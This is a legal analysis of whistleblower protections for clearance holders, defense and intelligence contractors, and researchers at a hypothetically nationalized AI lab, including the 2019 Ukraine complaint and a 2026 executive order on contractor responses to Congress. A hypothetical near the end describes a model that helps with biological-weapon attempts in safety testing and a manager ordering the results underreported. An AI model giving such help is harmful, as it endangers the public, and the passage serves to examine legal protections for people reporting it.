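Workers on ordinary defense contracts have much stronger protection against dismissal than Snowden had. They lose much of that advantage if the government revokes their clearance, because courts rarely review that decision.

The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy base in Washington State that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of old criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures but not whether its judgment of Egan was correct. The Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance, that predicting who might betray secrets is a job for the executive branch, and that doubtful cases should be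 decided against the applicant.

Egan was not a whistleblower, but judges later applied the ruling to people who were. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), the Federal Circuit held that the board could not consider a claim that an agency had suspended a clearance to punish whistleblowing. A ban on reprisal is easy to avoid if an official can remove a critic by questioning their trustworthiness and no judge may review the reason. A 2012 U.S. Senate report on the civil servants' law criticized the lack of a remedy for people who lost their clearances this way.

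There is a serious argument against letting courts review clearance decisions. A judge who wrongly orders an agency to trust someone with secrets cannot undo the harm. The security office may also be relying on evidence, such as an intercepted message, that it cannot show the person. But a court could find that an official retaliated and award money without restoring the clearance. *Egan* left room for this, because it described courts as reluctant to intervene unless Congress provides otherwise.

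Courts have allowed small exceptions. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington let an FBI employee sue for discrimination over colleagues' reports about him to the security office, but only if the colleagues knew the information they reported was false. But in *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the same court refused to hear another FBI employee's constitutional claims about the loss of a clearance.

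Unlike many government employees, a defense contractor's employee who is about to lose a clearance can usually get written reasons and a hearing before a Defense Department judge. President Eisenhower established this process in Executive Order 10865, in response to *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled for William Greene, an engineer at a defense company who had lost his clearance on the word of witnesses he never got to question. The judge at the hearing decides whether the person can be trusted with secrets, not why the security office opened the case. A whistleblower who once took notes home can therefore lose even if the office ignores the same lapse by everyone else.

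### The law against clearance reprisals

Congress responded to *Egan* in 2014 by banning clearance reprisals without involving the courts. Under 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j), agency officials may not act against someone's security clearance or access to classified information because of a protected disclosure. The ban has covered contractors' employees since 2018.

| | Dismissal from a defense contract: section 4701 | Dismissal from an intelligence contract: section 3234(c) | Loss of a clearance: section 3341(j) |
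|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complain | Three years | None in the statute | 90 days from notice of the decision |
| What the other side must prove | It would have acted anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | The same, under the panel's procedures | The same, but only as more likely than not, and with "utmost deference" to the agency's view of the threat |
| Who decides in the end | A jury, if the worker sues | The agency head | The Director of National Intelligence |
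| Money | Back pay and damages, with no cap | Unclear | Back pay, and damages of up to $300,000 |

Workers are most likely to miss the 90-day limit, since they may be used to hearing that they have three years. An agency may extend the limit for someone who never received the notice or could not act in time for reasons beyond their control. An inspector general then has 180 days to gather the facts, and can extend this period in writing. If the agency rules against the worker, she has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence, who has no deadline for deciding. She can also ask for an external review panel.

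The agency must show that it would have acted without the disclosure, but requiring "utmost deference" to the agency can undo this rule, because whoever decides must largely accept the agency's own account of how dangerous the worker is. The worker has a better chance if she shows that others were treated more leniently. Fox described a contractor who searched 159 people's security files without permission in 2021. The government took 16 months to arrange a first interview and another 15 to remove the contractor. An agency that suspended a whistleblower within a week over a minor lapse would have trouble explaining the difference.

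Section 3341(j), which deals with security clearances, protects reports to fewer recipients than section 4701 does. It covers reports to supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general and the Director of National Intelligence, among others, but not to Justice Department prosecutors. If a shipyard welder tells only a prosecutor about faked inspections, section 4701 protects him from dismissal, but section 3341(j) does not protect his clearance. If he sends the same report to an inspector general, he has both protections.

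#### Long suspensions

The biggest gap in section 3341(j) concerns suspensions. A worker whose clearance is suspended during an investigation cannot appeal if the suspension lasts a year or less. The suspension can last longer if the agency head or a deputy certifies that more time is needed to prevent "imminent harm to the national security", and the section sets no maximum length.

Agencies need some power to suspend a clearance before they have proof, since someone suspected of spying can't keep reading secret files while investigators check. For a government employee, the harm is usually bearable. Congress told agencies to let people keep their "government employment status" during an appeal where practicable, so a CIA analyst may do unclassified work or wait at home. A contractor's employee has no such status. Her company bills the government for her hours, so it loses money on her every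 day she cannot work on the contract. Few companies will keep paying her for a year, and she may lose her job before she is allowed to challenge the suspension.

### Losing the job without losing the clearance

An official can often force out a contractor's employee without revoking or suspending her clearance. Access to a classified program also requires a need to know, and the program's managers decide who has one. They can take her off the access list, close her computer account or deactivate her badge. She then keeps her top secret clearance but can no longer do her job. The contractor employee at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described much the same treatment.

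Section 3341 may cover removal from a classified program. It defines an access determination as a decision about whether someone both is eligible for classified information and has a need to know it. A worker could argue that her removal was such a decision. The agency would answer that the program needed fewer people and that nobody made a finding about her. She would also have trouble showing when her 90 days started, because they run from notice of a decision and all she received was a badge that no longer worked.

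Section 3234(c) suits this situation better, because it covers any significant change in duties and binds the officials who order or recommend one. However, it protects only employees of contractors to covered intelligence elements. If the Army takes a worker off a classified program, her claim under section 4701 has to be based on what her company did next. If the company finds her other work at the same pay, she may have no claim against anyone. Suing over the access itself is unlikely to help. In *Beattie v. Boeing* (1994), the Tenth Circuit relied on *Egan* to reject an employee's suit over Boeing's refusal to let him work on the Air Force One program.

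A worker who leaves her job also loses the company's sponsorship of her clearance, and the government may then close an investigation without reaching a conclusion. Her record then shows an unresolved security incident, which she cannot clear up until another company sponsors her, and many companies would rather hire someone with a clean record. A clearance also lapses if its holder goes too long, traditionally two years, without a job that needs it. The NSA analyst's 18 months would use up most of that time.

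### An engineer who wins and cannot return

Suppose an engineer earns $150,000 a year working on a classified radar for the Air Force. In January 2027 she tells the Defense Department's inspector general that her company has falsified test results. On February 1 the company reports that she once took handwritten notes home, which is true, and the Air Force suspends her clearance while it investigates. The company fires her on February 15 because she can no longer work on the radar.

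She files a reprisal complaint under section 4701 on March 1. The agency issues no order, so she can sue starting September 27. She cannot yet appeal the suspension, because it has lasted less than a year. Meanwhile she falls behind on her mortgage. On January 10, 2028, the government revokes her clearance after a hearing, citing the notes and her debts. Debt is a standard ground for revocation, because people who owe money are easier to bribe.

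At the trial in 2029, her lawyer does not challenge the clearance decision and instead asks why the company fired her. Two other engineers had lost access to the radar in the previous three years, and the company gave both of them unclassified work until the government decided their cases. Her manager had written that she should not get the same offer after "what she did to us". The company cannot show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway, and the jury finds that the firing was a reprisal.

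The two sides then argue about back pay. The company says it owes her nothing after January 10, 2028, because she could not have worked on the radar after that. This would limit her back pay to about $135,000. She answers that she would have kept the unclassified job, and that she would not have fallen into debt if the company had not fired her. The judge may well agree with her and may order the company to take her back, but only for unclassified work, since no judge in this case can give her a clearance.

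She needs section 3341(j) for that, and she must appeal within the agency by April 9, 2028. The jury won't give its verdict until a year later, so she can't wait for the trial to prove the reprisal. If she appeals in time, the agency needs to show only that it would more likely than not have revoked her clearance without her report. It can cite the notes and the debts, and the person deciding must give the utmost deference to its view of the risk, so she will probably lose.

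She might win if the Air Force usually only warns people who take notes home. The agency could then restore her clearance and pay her up to $300,000 in damages on top of back pay. The radar's program manager can still say that someone else has her place now and she no longer has a need to know.

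## Taking a classified concern to Congress

The engineer's jury could not examine why the Air Force took her clearance, and the NSA analyst could not get a jury trial. Congress can ask about both cases because it funds the programs and its committees oversee them. But a contractor employee cannot simply take classified evidence to a committee's office. For intelligence work, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out a procedure, and the worker's own agency controls part of it.

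### Where the procedure came from

In 1995 Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, told Representative Robert Torricelli that a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll had links to the killings of an American innkeeper and a guerrilla leader married to an American lawyer. Torricelli, who sat on the House intelligence committee, made the matter public. The CIA later withdrew Nuccio's access to its classified information, and he left the State Department.

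The Senate then passed a bill that would have let employees take classified evidence of wrongdoing straight to a committee. The Justice Department objected that, under the Constitution, the President decides who sees national security secrets. Congress settled on a compromise in which the complaint goes first to an inspector general and then through the agency head. Congress wrote in the act that the lack of such a procedure "may have impaired the flow of information" to the intelligence committees, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. President Clinton signed the act but maintained that he could still control the disclosure of classified information to Congress. Later administrations have taken the same position.

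### What counts as an urgent concern

The procedure is open only to someone with an urgent concern, which can be any of three things:

- a serious or flagrant failing in the way an intelligence activity is funded or run, including an abuse or a breach of a law or executive order, if classified information is involved;
- a false statement to Congress, or a deliberate withholding from it, on an important fact about an intelligence activity;
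- a reprisal, or a threat of one, against someone for reporting an urgent concern.

An "urgent concern" does not have to be pressing, but it must be more than a disagreement about policy. An analyst would have one if she learned that her agency had hidden a satellite's failure from the congressional committees, but not if she only thought the agency spent too much on satellites.

The definition covers breaches of executive orders and even serious problems that break no law. John Reidy's warning about the CIA's flawed communications system would probably have qualified.

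It does not help people whose classified information is unrelated to intelligence. An engineer who finds false test results on a classified Air Force radar can report them to an inspector general or a member of Congress under section 4701, but no comparable statute sets out how she can deliver the classified details. Her safest first step is the Defense Department's inspector general, who can receive them securely.

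### The steps and their deadlines

Three statutes contain almost the same procedure. Which one applies depends on where the complaint goes.

| Statute | Who can use it | Who receives the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3517(d)(5) | Staff of the CIA and its contractors | The CIA's inspector general |
| 5 U.S.C. 416 | Staff of the NSA, DIA, NGA, NRO and FBI and of their contractors, among others | The Defense Department's inspector general or the agency's own, or for the FBI the Justice Department's |
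| 50 U.S.C. 3033(k)(5) | Staff of any intelligence element and of contractors to the intelligence community | The Intelligence Community Inspector General |

Older guides cite the second statute as section 8H of the Inspector General Act. Congress moved it to its present place in December 2022.

Suppose the NSA analyst files a complaint with the Intelligence Community Inspector General on March 1, 2027. The inspector general has 14 calendar days, until March 15, to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". If so, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven more days, until March 22, to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The Director may add comments. The inspector general must tell the analyst about each step within three days. Under the other two statutes, the agency head takes the Director's place.

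If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the analyst may go to the committees herself. She must first give the Director, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice that she intends to contact the committees. She must then get and follow the Director's instructions for doing so securely. The statute sets no deadline for the Director to give them.

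An analyst's right to approach the committees directly depends on what the inspector general does, not on what the Director does. If the inspector general finds her complaint credible but the Director refuses to forward it, the statute gives her no right to go to the committees herself. A worker with a weak complaint can therefore have a clearer path to Congress than a worker with a strong one. Nor can the analyst ask a judge to intervene, because the statute bars judicial review of either official's actions under it.

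One safeguard, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a person who has submitted a complaint may tell members of the intelligence committees that it exists and when she filed it, though not what is in it. A committee that knows the date can track how long the complaint has been pending and ask about it. A worker should normally use this right on the day she files.

#### Contractors and reprisals

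All three statutes explicitly include contractors' employees. The version for the Intelligence Community Inspector General covers employees of contractors to any part of the intelligence community, so the interpreter whose firm works only for Army intelligence can use it, even though neither section 4701 nor section 3234(c) protects that interpreter from dismissal.

The 1998 act did not ban reprisals. Congress added a ban in 2010, but it has no means of enforcement. In 2018 Congress added section 3234(c), which does not protect the interpreter. The 2010 ban may not cover her either.

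### The Ukraine complaint

The procedure was severely tested in 2019 by a complaint from a government employee rather than a contractor's. In a phone call on July 25, President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden, then a likely opponent in the next election, and Biden's son. An intelligence officer who had heard about the call from colleagues filed a complaint on August 12 with Michael Atkinson, the Intelligence Community Inspector General. The officer accused Trump of using his office to solicit a foreign country's interference in the election, and alleged that White House staff had moved the record of the call to a computer system reserved for especially sensitive secrets.

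Atkinson took the full 14 days and sent the complaint on August 26 to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, as a credible urgent concern. Maguire should have forwarded it to Congress by September 2. Instead, he consulted the White House and the Justice Department and withheld it.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, advised the acting Director of National Intelligence on September 3, 2019, that he did not have to send the complaint to Congress. An urgent concern must involve an "intelligence activity" within the Director's responsibility and authority. The office reasoned that a President's call to a foreign leader is diplomacy, and that the President is not a member of the intelligence community or supervised by the Director. In its view, Congress wanted to hear about failings inside the intelligence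 agencies, and possible crimes by anyone else should go to prosecutors. The department's criminal division reviewed the call as a possible campaign finance offense and decided not to pursue it.

Atkinson disagreed. In a September 17 letter to the House committee, he wrote that the complaint concerned one of the most important of the Director's responsibilities. He meant protecting American elections from foreign interference. The intelligence agencies watch for such interference, and a 2018 executive order requires the Director to assess it after each federal election. In October, about 70 inspectors general asked the Justice Department, through their joint council, to withdraw its opinion. They warned that whistleblowers would stop coming forward if an agency could overrule an inspector general's finding.

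The Justice Department had a reasonable argument about what the statute's words mean. A request for a political favor is not an intelligence operation, even if the intelligence agencies would care about the answer. The allegation about the computer system fits the definition better, since storing secrets is part of running an intelligence activity. Atkinson had the stronger argument about who decides whether a complaint qualifies. The statute directs the Director to forward what the inspector general transmits and allows him to add comments, which would be an odd provision if he could refuse to forward it.

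The choice of statute also made some difference. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in September 2019 that the Intelligence Community Inspector General's statute limited urgent concerns to activities within the Director's authority, while the CIA's statute and the general one did not. Had the complaint gone through the CIA's inspector general, the department could not have argued that the call was outside the Director's authority, though it could still have argued that the call was not an intelligence activity.

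The complaint reached Congress because Atkinson told the committees on September 9 that it existed. He did not reveal its contents, but his notice was enough for the House committee to subpoena Maguire and for the press to find out the subject. The White House released its record of the call on September 25 and allowed the committees to see the complaint. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump dismissed Atkinson that April.

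A contractor's employee in the same position would have depended just as much on one official's willingness to defy the Director's lawyers, and would have had far less protection at work while waiting.

### What Congress changed afterward

Congress did more to protect the people who use the channel than to keep the channel open. It wrote the external review panels into law in December 2019 and widened section 3234 in 2022. A 2022 law also requires specific reasons for removing an inspector general, partly in response to letters like the one in which Trump told Congress only that he no longer had the fullest confidence in Atkinson.

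The Office of Legal Counsel's argument concerns both who decides and what the term "urgent concern" covers, and each part needs a different fix. Senate drafts written after the dispute included a sentence giving the inspector general sole authority to decide whether a matter is an urgent concern, and a worker's lawyer should check whether the current text of the applicable statute includes it. But an inspector general with sole authority would still have to apply the definition, and one who shared the Justice Department's reading would reject a complaint like the Ukraine one even if the Director played no part.

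The Director's role as the gatekeeper for workers who approach the committees themselves also survived, and it caused the next dispute.

### The complaint about the Director

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard's conduct as Director of National Intelligence had gone months without reaching Congress. An intelligence official had filed it in May 2025. According to press accounts, the complaint alleged that Gabbard had restricted the circulation of a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political reasons.

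The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found in June that the allegation against Gabbard did not appear credible, and she could not reach a conclusion about the other allegation. That finding gave the official the right to go to the committees directly, but only with security instructions from the Director, who was the person accused. The instructions did not come until the following winter. Christopher Fox, by then the inspector general, showed the complaint to a small group of congressional leaders in early February.

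Gabbard denied wrongdoing. She argued that the 21-day timetable applies only to complaints that an inspector general finds credible, and said nobody had told her until December that she needed to issue instructions. Her office called the complaint baseless. Officials also blamed the delay on the sensitivity of the material, the change of inspector general and the long government shutdown. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the law required much faster delivery.

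Gabbard was right that the seven-day deadline binds the Director only after a finding of credibility. But a right to contact Congress is of little use if the Director can delay it indefinitely, and Congress cannot have meant to let the subject of a complaint decide how long the wait lasts. The general statute, section 416, lets an agency head with a conflict of interest return the complaint, which then goes to the Director of National Intelligence. When the Director has the conflict, the complaint has no obvious recipient.

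Fox later told Congress that he would probably not have classed the allegations as an urgent concern. If he is right, the official was not entitled to use this procedure. Two inspectors general in the same office read the same definition differently within a year, so anyone choosing where to file cannot be sure that a concern will qualify.

### The executive order of November 2026

A committee needs documents and witnesses to check a complaint, and when the complaint is about a contractor, the company holds much of that evidence. On November 20, 2026, President Trump signed an order that gives the White House a say in what companies hand over.

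Trump issued the order after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress but before they take control in January, with government contracts among their main targets, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Earlier that week, the White House counsel, Will Scharf, had told federal agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. The order extends that control to tens of thousands of businesses.

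Executive Order 14438, the White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026), requires contractors and subcontractors to immediately alert the White House and the contracting agency to any pending or future congressional request about their work for the executive branch or their communications with it. They must also withhold any communications that either considers privileged. According to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026), agencies must consider canceling the contracts of companies that disobey, or suspending or barring them from federal work, and must hold main contractors responsible for their subcontractors. The Office of Management and Budget must write guidance.

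#### The administration's case

The order rests on executive privilege, the President's power to keep some internal deliberations confidential. Trump argued in it that officials will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if Congress can get it from them, which would "stymie the operation of critical Government programs". He also argued that companies may not know what the government's interests are, so each side ends up running its own lawsuit over the same request. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) quotes these passages at length. Trump also asserted in the order that Congress needs a valid legislative purpose for its requests and cannot have privileged material until the executive branch has had a chance to object.

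Some of this is sound. The Supreme Court does require congressional subpoenas to serve a legislative purpose, and courts have let the government protect its own information in a company's files. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked the company for help with wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to rule for either branch, told them to negotiate, and later set terms for limited access.

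In the AT&T case, the government had to go to court and defend its claim to a judge. Under the order, it can instead tell the company to keep quiet and threaten its contracts, and Congress then has to go to court.

Executive privilege is narrower than the instructions companies may receive. It most strongly protects communications with the President and close White House advisers. Emails between a contractor and an Army program office usually qualify, if at all, for a weaker privilege that covers officials' deliberations before a decision. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 1997, in a grand jury case about a former agriculture secretary, that this weaker privilege does not apply where there is reason to believe government misconduct occurred. A whistleblower's complaint would lead a committee to ask for evidence of such misconduct.

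#### What it does to companies

A company can decline to answer an informal letter from a committee, so in that case the order does it little harm. But defying a subpoena can be a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority*, describes the choice as one between an "existential risk" to the business now and contempt proceedings later. Ahdout (2026), in *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order*, also warns that the order may force contractors to risk contempt of Congress.

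Most companies will lean toward obeying the White House because they could lose contracts sooner than they would be prosecuted for contempt of Congress. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute contempt, and it is unlikely to charge a company for following the President's instructions. A later administration could, within the five-year limit for federal crimes. An agency can usually end a contract at its own convenience within weeks. Barring a company from all federal work takes longer, since procurement rules require notice and a chance to respond.

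Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the order was "clearly unconstitutional". Robert Garcia, the Democrat who expects to lead the House oversight committee, called it an attack on Congress's right to conduct oversight. A court may narrow the order, but a company deciding how to answer a subpoena in January will not have that ruling.

#### What it does to an employee

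Will reports Tillipman's point that whistleblower statutes protect people from reprisal for disclosing misconduct to Congress, but do not protect contractors from losing work because they answered an oversight request. The Senate's bill, S. 4631, would extend section 4701 to contractors themselves, but its remedies could be used mainly against other contractors, so it would not clearly help a company that the government punished.

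The employee is in a different position. Suppose an engineer on an ordinary Army contract emails a member of Congress unclassified proof that her company has falsified test results. She volunteered it, so the company has no congressional request to report. Section 4701 protects the email, and a President cannot repeal a statute by executive order. Executive orders also normally tell agencies to carry them out consistently with existing law. Section 4701 would still protect her even though the White House might call some of the attached messages privileged, because the section excludes intelligence matters but not privileged ones.

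Her position is less secure if a committee's investigator writes back with questions. The company may treat this as a request about its government work, report it to the White House and tell her not to reply. A reply that contains evidence of misconduct would still be a protected disclosure. Under section 4701, a company policy cannot waive her rights, so a new rule against unapproved contact with Congress would not be a defense to a reprisal claim. She does not have this protection if she sends the investigator material that does not show misconduct, or if she answers on the company's behalf.

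The company might also argue that an official ordered it to fire her. Section 4701's exception for nondiscretionary directives covers only those from Defense Department and NASA officials, so an order from a White House lawyer would not qualify. The same exception in section 4712 covers any "executive branch official", which leaves employees of civilian contractors more exposed. Under either section, the order as reported directs companies to withhold information but does not direct them to punish anyone. A company that dismissed a worker for speaking to Congress would have to show that a further, binding instruction required the dismissal.

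The more likely harm is that the officials she accused will find out she complained. If the committee responds to her email by asking the company for the test records, the company must tell the White House and the Army at once, and a request that names one test on one date may be enough to identify her. She should ask the committee's staff to request a wide range of records and to leave her name and wording out of the letter.

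The order does not change the first stages for the NSA analyst. Her complaint goes to an inspector general and then to the Director, who is required by statute to forward it if it is credible. But when the committee asks her company for the records that would prove her claim, the White House can tell the company to withhold them, and the committee may have only her account to weigh against the agency's.

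## How the rules would apply to staff of a nationalized AI lab

An analyst at an NSA contractor knows which agency her company serves, but the staff of a nationalized AI lab would not know which whistleblower law covered them until officials chose a legal form for the takeover. Those officials would probably be thinking about security, money and speed, not whistleblowing.

### The forms that state control could take

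The best-known prediction comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that the government would be in charge of developing superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could keep such a system from Chinese spies or be trusted to command it. He allowed that researchers might end up employed by the military, but expected "a more suave orchestration", in which the labs merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave".

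Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considered a single project under direct government control. She pointed out that officials might create one without nationalizing any company. They could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model.

Other proposals would change who owns the labs. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed turning the companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wanted the state to seize them without rescuing their owners.

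The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats seizure as a last resort and describes a "soft nationalization" that is already under way. The government first gets reports and test results, then gains a say over training runs and releases, and finally has classified development work done inside companies that remain private.

The events of 2026 fit that description fairly well. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get the software anyway, Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported. Within days the administration designated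 Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim", and Anthropic won that case in August. A second designation was still before the appeals court in Washington, and in September a department official said the label still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

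A June executive order set up a voluntary 30-day period in which officials can test new models before release, and the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to the Cairo Review. The review process exempts open models, whose code users can customize, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In June Trump spoke warmly of public ownership (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By July OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*).

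A lab's staff would not become contractor employees just by the government owning 5 percent of the company or testing its models, because sections 4701 and 4712 depend on a contract or grant.

| Form | Main law | Refusal right | Who investigates | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency employs the staff | Section 2302 | Yes, for orders that would break a law, rule or regulation | Office of Special Counsel | Court of appeals, after the Merit Systems Protection Board; no jury |
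| Defense Department contractor | Section 4701 | No | The department's inspector general | Federal trial court, with a jury on request |
| Energy Department laboratory run by a contractor | Section 4712 and part 708 | Limited to health and safety | The department's inspector general under section 4712; its own hearing process under part 708 | The same as for a defense contractor, but only under section 4712 |
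| Contractor to an intelligence agency | Section 3234(c), if the agency is a covered element | No | The agency's inspector general, then possibly an external panel | None under the section |
| Private company under compulsory orders | Section 4701 or 4712 if the order creates a contract; otherwise mainly state law | Under some state laws | An inspector general if there is a contract | Usually state court |

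Federal employment looks best on paper because it is the only form with a general refusal right, but the President can weaken its protections. Section 2302 does not cover policy-making jobs or any position the President excludes for reasons of "good administration". It also does not cover a unit that the President designates as mainly doing intelligence work, if the designation comes before the reprisal. An AI lab would not naturally fit that description, but courts may not examine the designation closely. In March 2025 Trump used a similar power in labor law to end union bargaining at much of the government, including the Environmental Protection Agency, and appeals courts let the order take effect while unions challenged it.

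If the lab were a defense contractor, its employees' protection would depend heavily on its agreement with the government. Section 4701 probably would not cover them if officials used an "other transaction" agreement, as they often do with technology companies. The exception for nondiscretionary directives would also matter more than it did at Crane, where the Navy official had no power to order the technician's removal. If the government directed the lab day to day, it would very likely write that power into the contract.

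#### Companies under compulsory orders

The law is least clear for a company that stays private but takes government orders. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates the act's ordinary power, which puts the government's orders ahead of a company's other orders, from two broader powers rarely used since the Korean War. One lets the government force a company to accept and perform a contract. The other lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary.

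A company that is required to accept a Defense Department contract is still a contractor, so section 4701 would probably protect its staff. An allocation order is harder to describe as a contract. If the government only told a company how to divide its computing power, the staff would have to rely on state law.

The act also shields anyone who obeys an order from liability for what results "directly or indirectly" from obeying it. Companies would most obviously use this defense against customers who sue over late deliveries. But if an official ordered a company to take a researcher off a project and she sued, the company could try the same defense.

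These powers may not all be available. Most of the act's authorities were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Trump invoked the act again in a memorandum on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026), which suggests Congress had extended at least some of them. The memorandum relied on purchasing and finance, so it does not show whether the power to compel was still in force.

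### Four cases

The table shows whether the law would protect each worker for reporting the problem, and for refusing to go along with it without reporting anything. It assumes that the worker's belief is reasonable and that any report goes to a permitted recipient. It also assumes that the federal agency does no intelligence work, the intelligence agency is a covered element, and the company under orders has no federal contract and operates in California.

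| Form | False safety report | Surveillance the researcher thinks illegal | Danger that breaks no law | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Report yes, refusal yes | Report yes, refusal only if obeying would really break the law | Report yes if the danger is specific, refusal no | Report yes, refusal if a law, rule or regulation forbids them |
| Defense contractor | Report yes, refusal no | Report yes unless it concerns an intelligence element, refusal no | Report yes if the danger is specific, refusal no | Report probably, refusal no |
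| Energy laboratory | Report yes, refusal arguable | Report probably, refusal no | Report yes if the danger is specific, refusal possibly | Report probably, refusal no |
| Intelligence contractor | Report yes, refusal no | Report yes, refusal no | Report yes, refusal no | Report yes, refusal no |
| Company under orders | Report yes, refusal yes | Report yes, refusal only if obeying would really break the law | Report only for the gravest risks, refusal no | Both only if a law forbids them |

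#### The false safety report

Suppose an engineer tests whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. The model helps in 14 of 200 attempts, but the contract allows only two. Her manager tells her to report only two to the contracting officer.

Knowingly making a false statement to the government is a crime whatever the lab's legal form. If the lab were a federal agency, a falsified report would go to the agency's own leadership, since there would be no contractor between the lab and the government. Section 2302 would protect an employee ordered to falsify the report, whether she disclosed the order or just refused it.

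At a defense contractor, she is in the same position as the parachute technician. Section 4701 would protect her if she sent the true figure to the contracting officer, who is a permitted recipient, but not if she quietly declined to sign.

If she worked at an Energy Department laboratory, section 4712 would protect her report, and she could argue that Part 708 protects her refusal. Part 708 protects employees who refuse to break a federal health or safety law, but a ban on lying to the government is not such a law. The regulation also protects refusals based on a reasonable fear of serious injury to the public, so she could say that hiding the 14 failures might let a dangerous model out of the laboratory. The department presumably wrote the rule with reactors and toxic chemicals in mind, so it is uncertain how its hearing officers would treat a test score.

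An employee of an intelligence contractor may not be protected if they report a concern to the contracting officer, the natural person to tell. 50 U.S.C. § 3234(c) covers a report to "a supervisor of the employing or contracting agency" who is responsible for the subject. A contracting officer manages an agreement but may not supervise anyone. The employee would be safer telling their own supervisor or the agency's inspector general.

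If the company were only handing over test results in a voluntary review before release, no federal contractor statute would apply. California's whistleblower law would protect both the report and the refusal, because obeying would plainly break the law. The California law also covers people who work in the state for contractors, including defense contractors. They could lose that protection if they moved to the kind of secure site Aschenbrenner describes and it was on federal land.

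If the government's payment depended on the test, she would also have a claim under the False Claims Act at any of the private employers.

#### The surveillance order

Suppose a manager tells a researcher to adapt a model to search Americans' private messages for people planning protests. The manager says the agency's lawyers have approved the work but will not show the researcher their opinion.

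This is close to one of the uses that Anthropic ruled out. Anthropic could refuse as a company, with its own lawyers and money, but a researcher at a lab that had accepted the Defense Department's terms would need an individual right to refuse.

A reasonable belief is enough to support a report under every federal statute in the table. Not having seen the legal opinion helps him a little, because his belief has to be judged on what he knew. Refusal is harder to protect, even for a federal employee, because he probably has to be right about the law and the order has to require him to break it. His manager would say that adapting software is legal and that only the people who later run the searches could commit an offense. The employee could answer that knowingly helping someone commit a crime is itself a crime.

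At a defense contractor, whether an employee is protected for reporting surveillance depends on which agency the surveillance is for. If the lab has no intelligence customers and the order comes from an ordinary Army command, section 4701 covers the report. If the work is for the NSA, the intelligence exclusion applies and section 3234(c) governs instead. If the work is for Army intelligence and the lab does no work for a covered intelligence community element, neither statute protects the employee.

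The intelligence exclusion could also remove section 4712's protection for employees of an Energy Department laboratory, because the department has an intelligence element and its laboratories do work for other intelligence agencies. Part 708 has no such exclusion. It would probably protect an employee who reported a substantial violation of law to an Energy Department official and followed the secrecy rules. But it would not protect an employee who refused to take part in illegal surveillance, because such surveillance is not a health or safety matter.

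A researcher employed by an intelligence contractor can report concerns to the inspector general, and can probably use the urgent concern procedure to reach the congressional intelligence committees. The researcher has no right to refuse an order.

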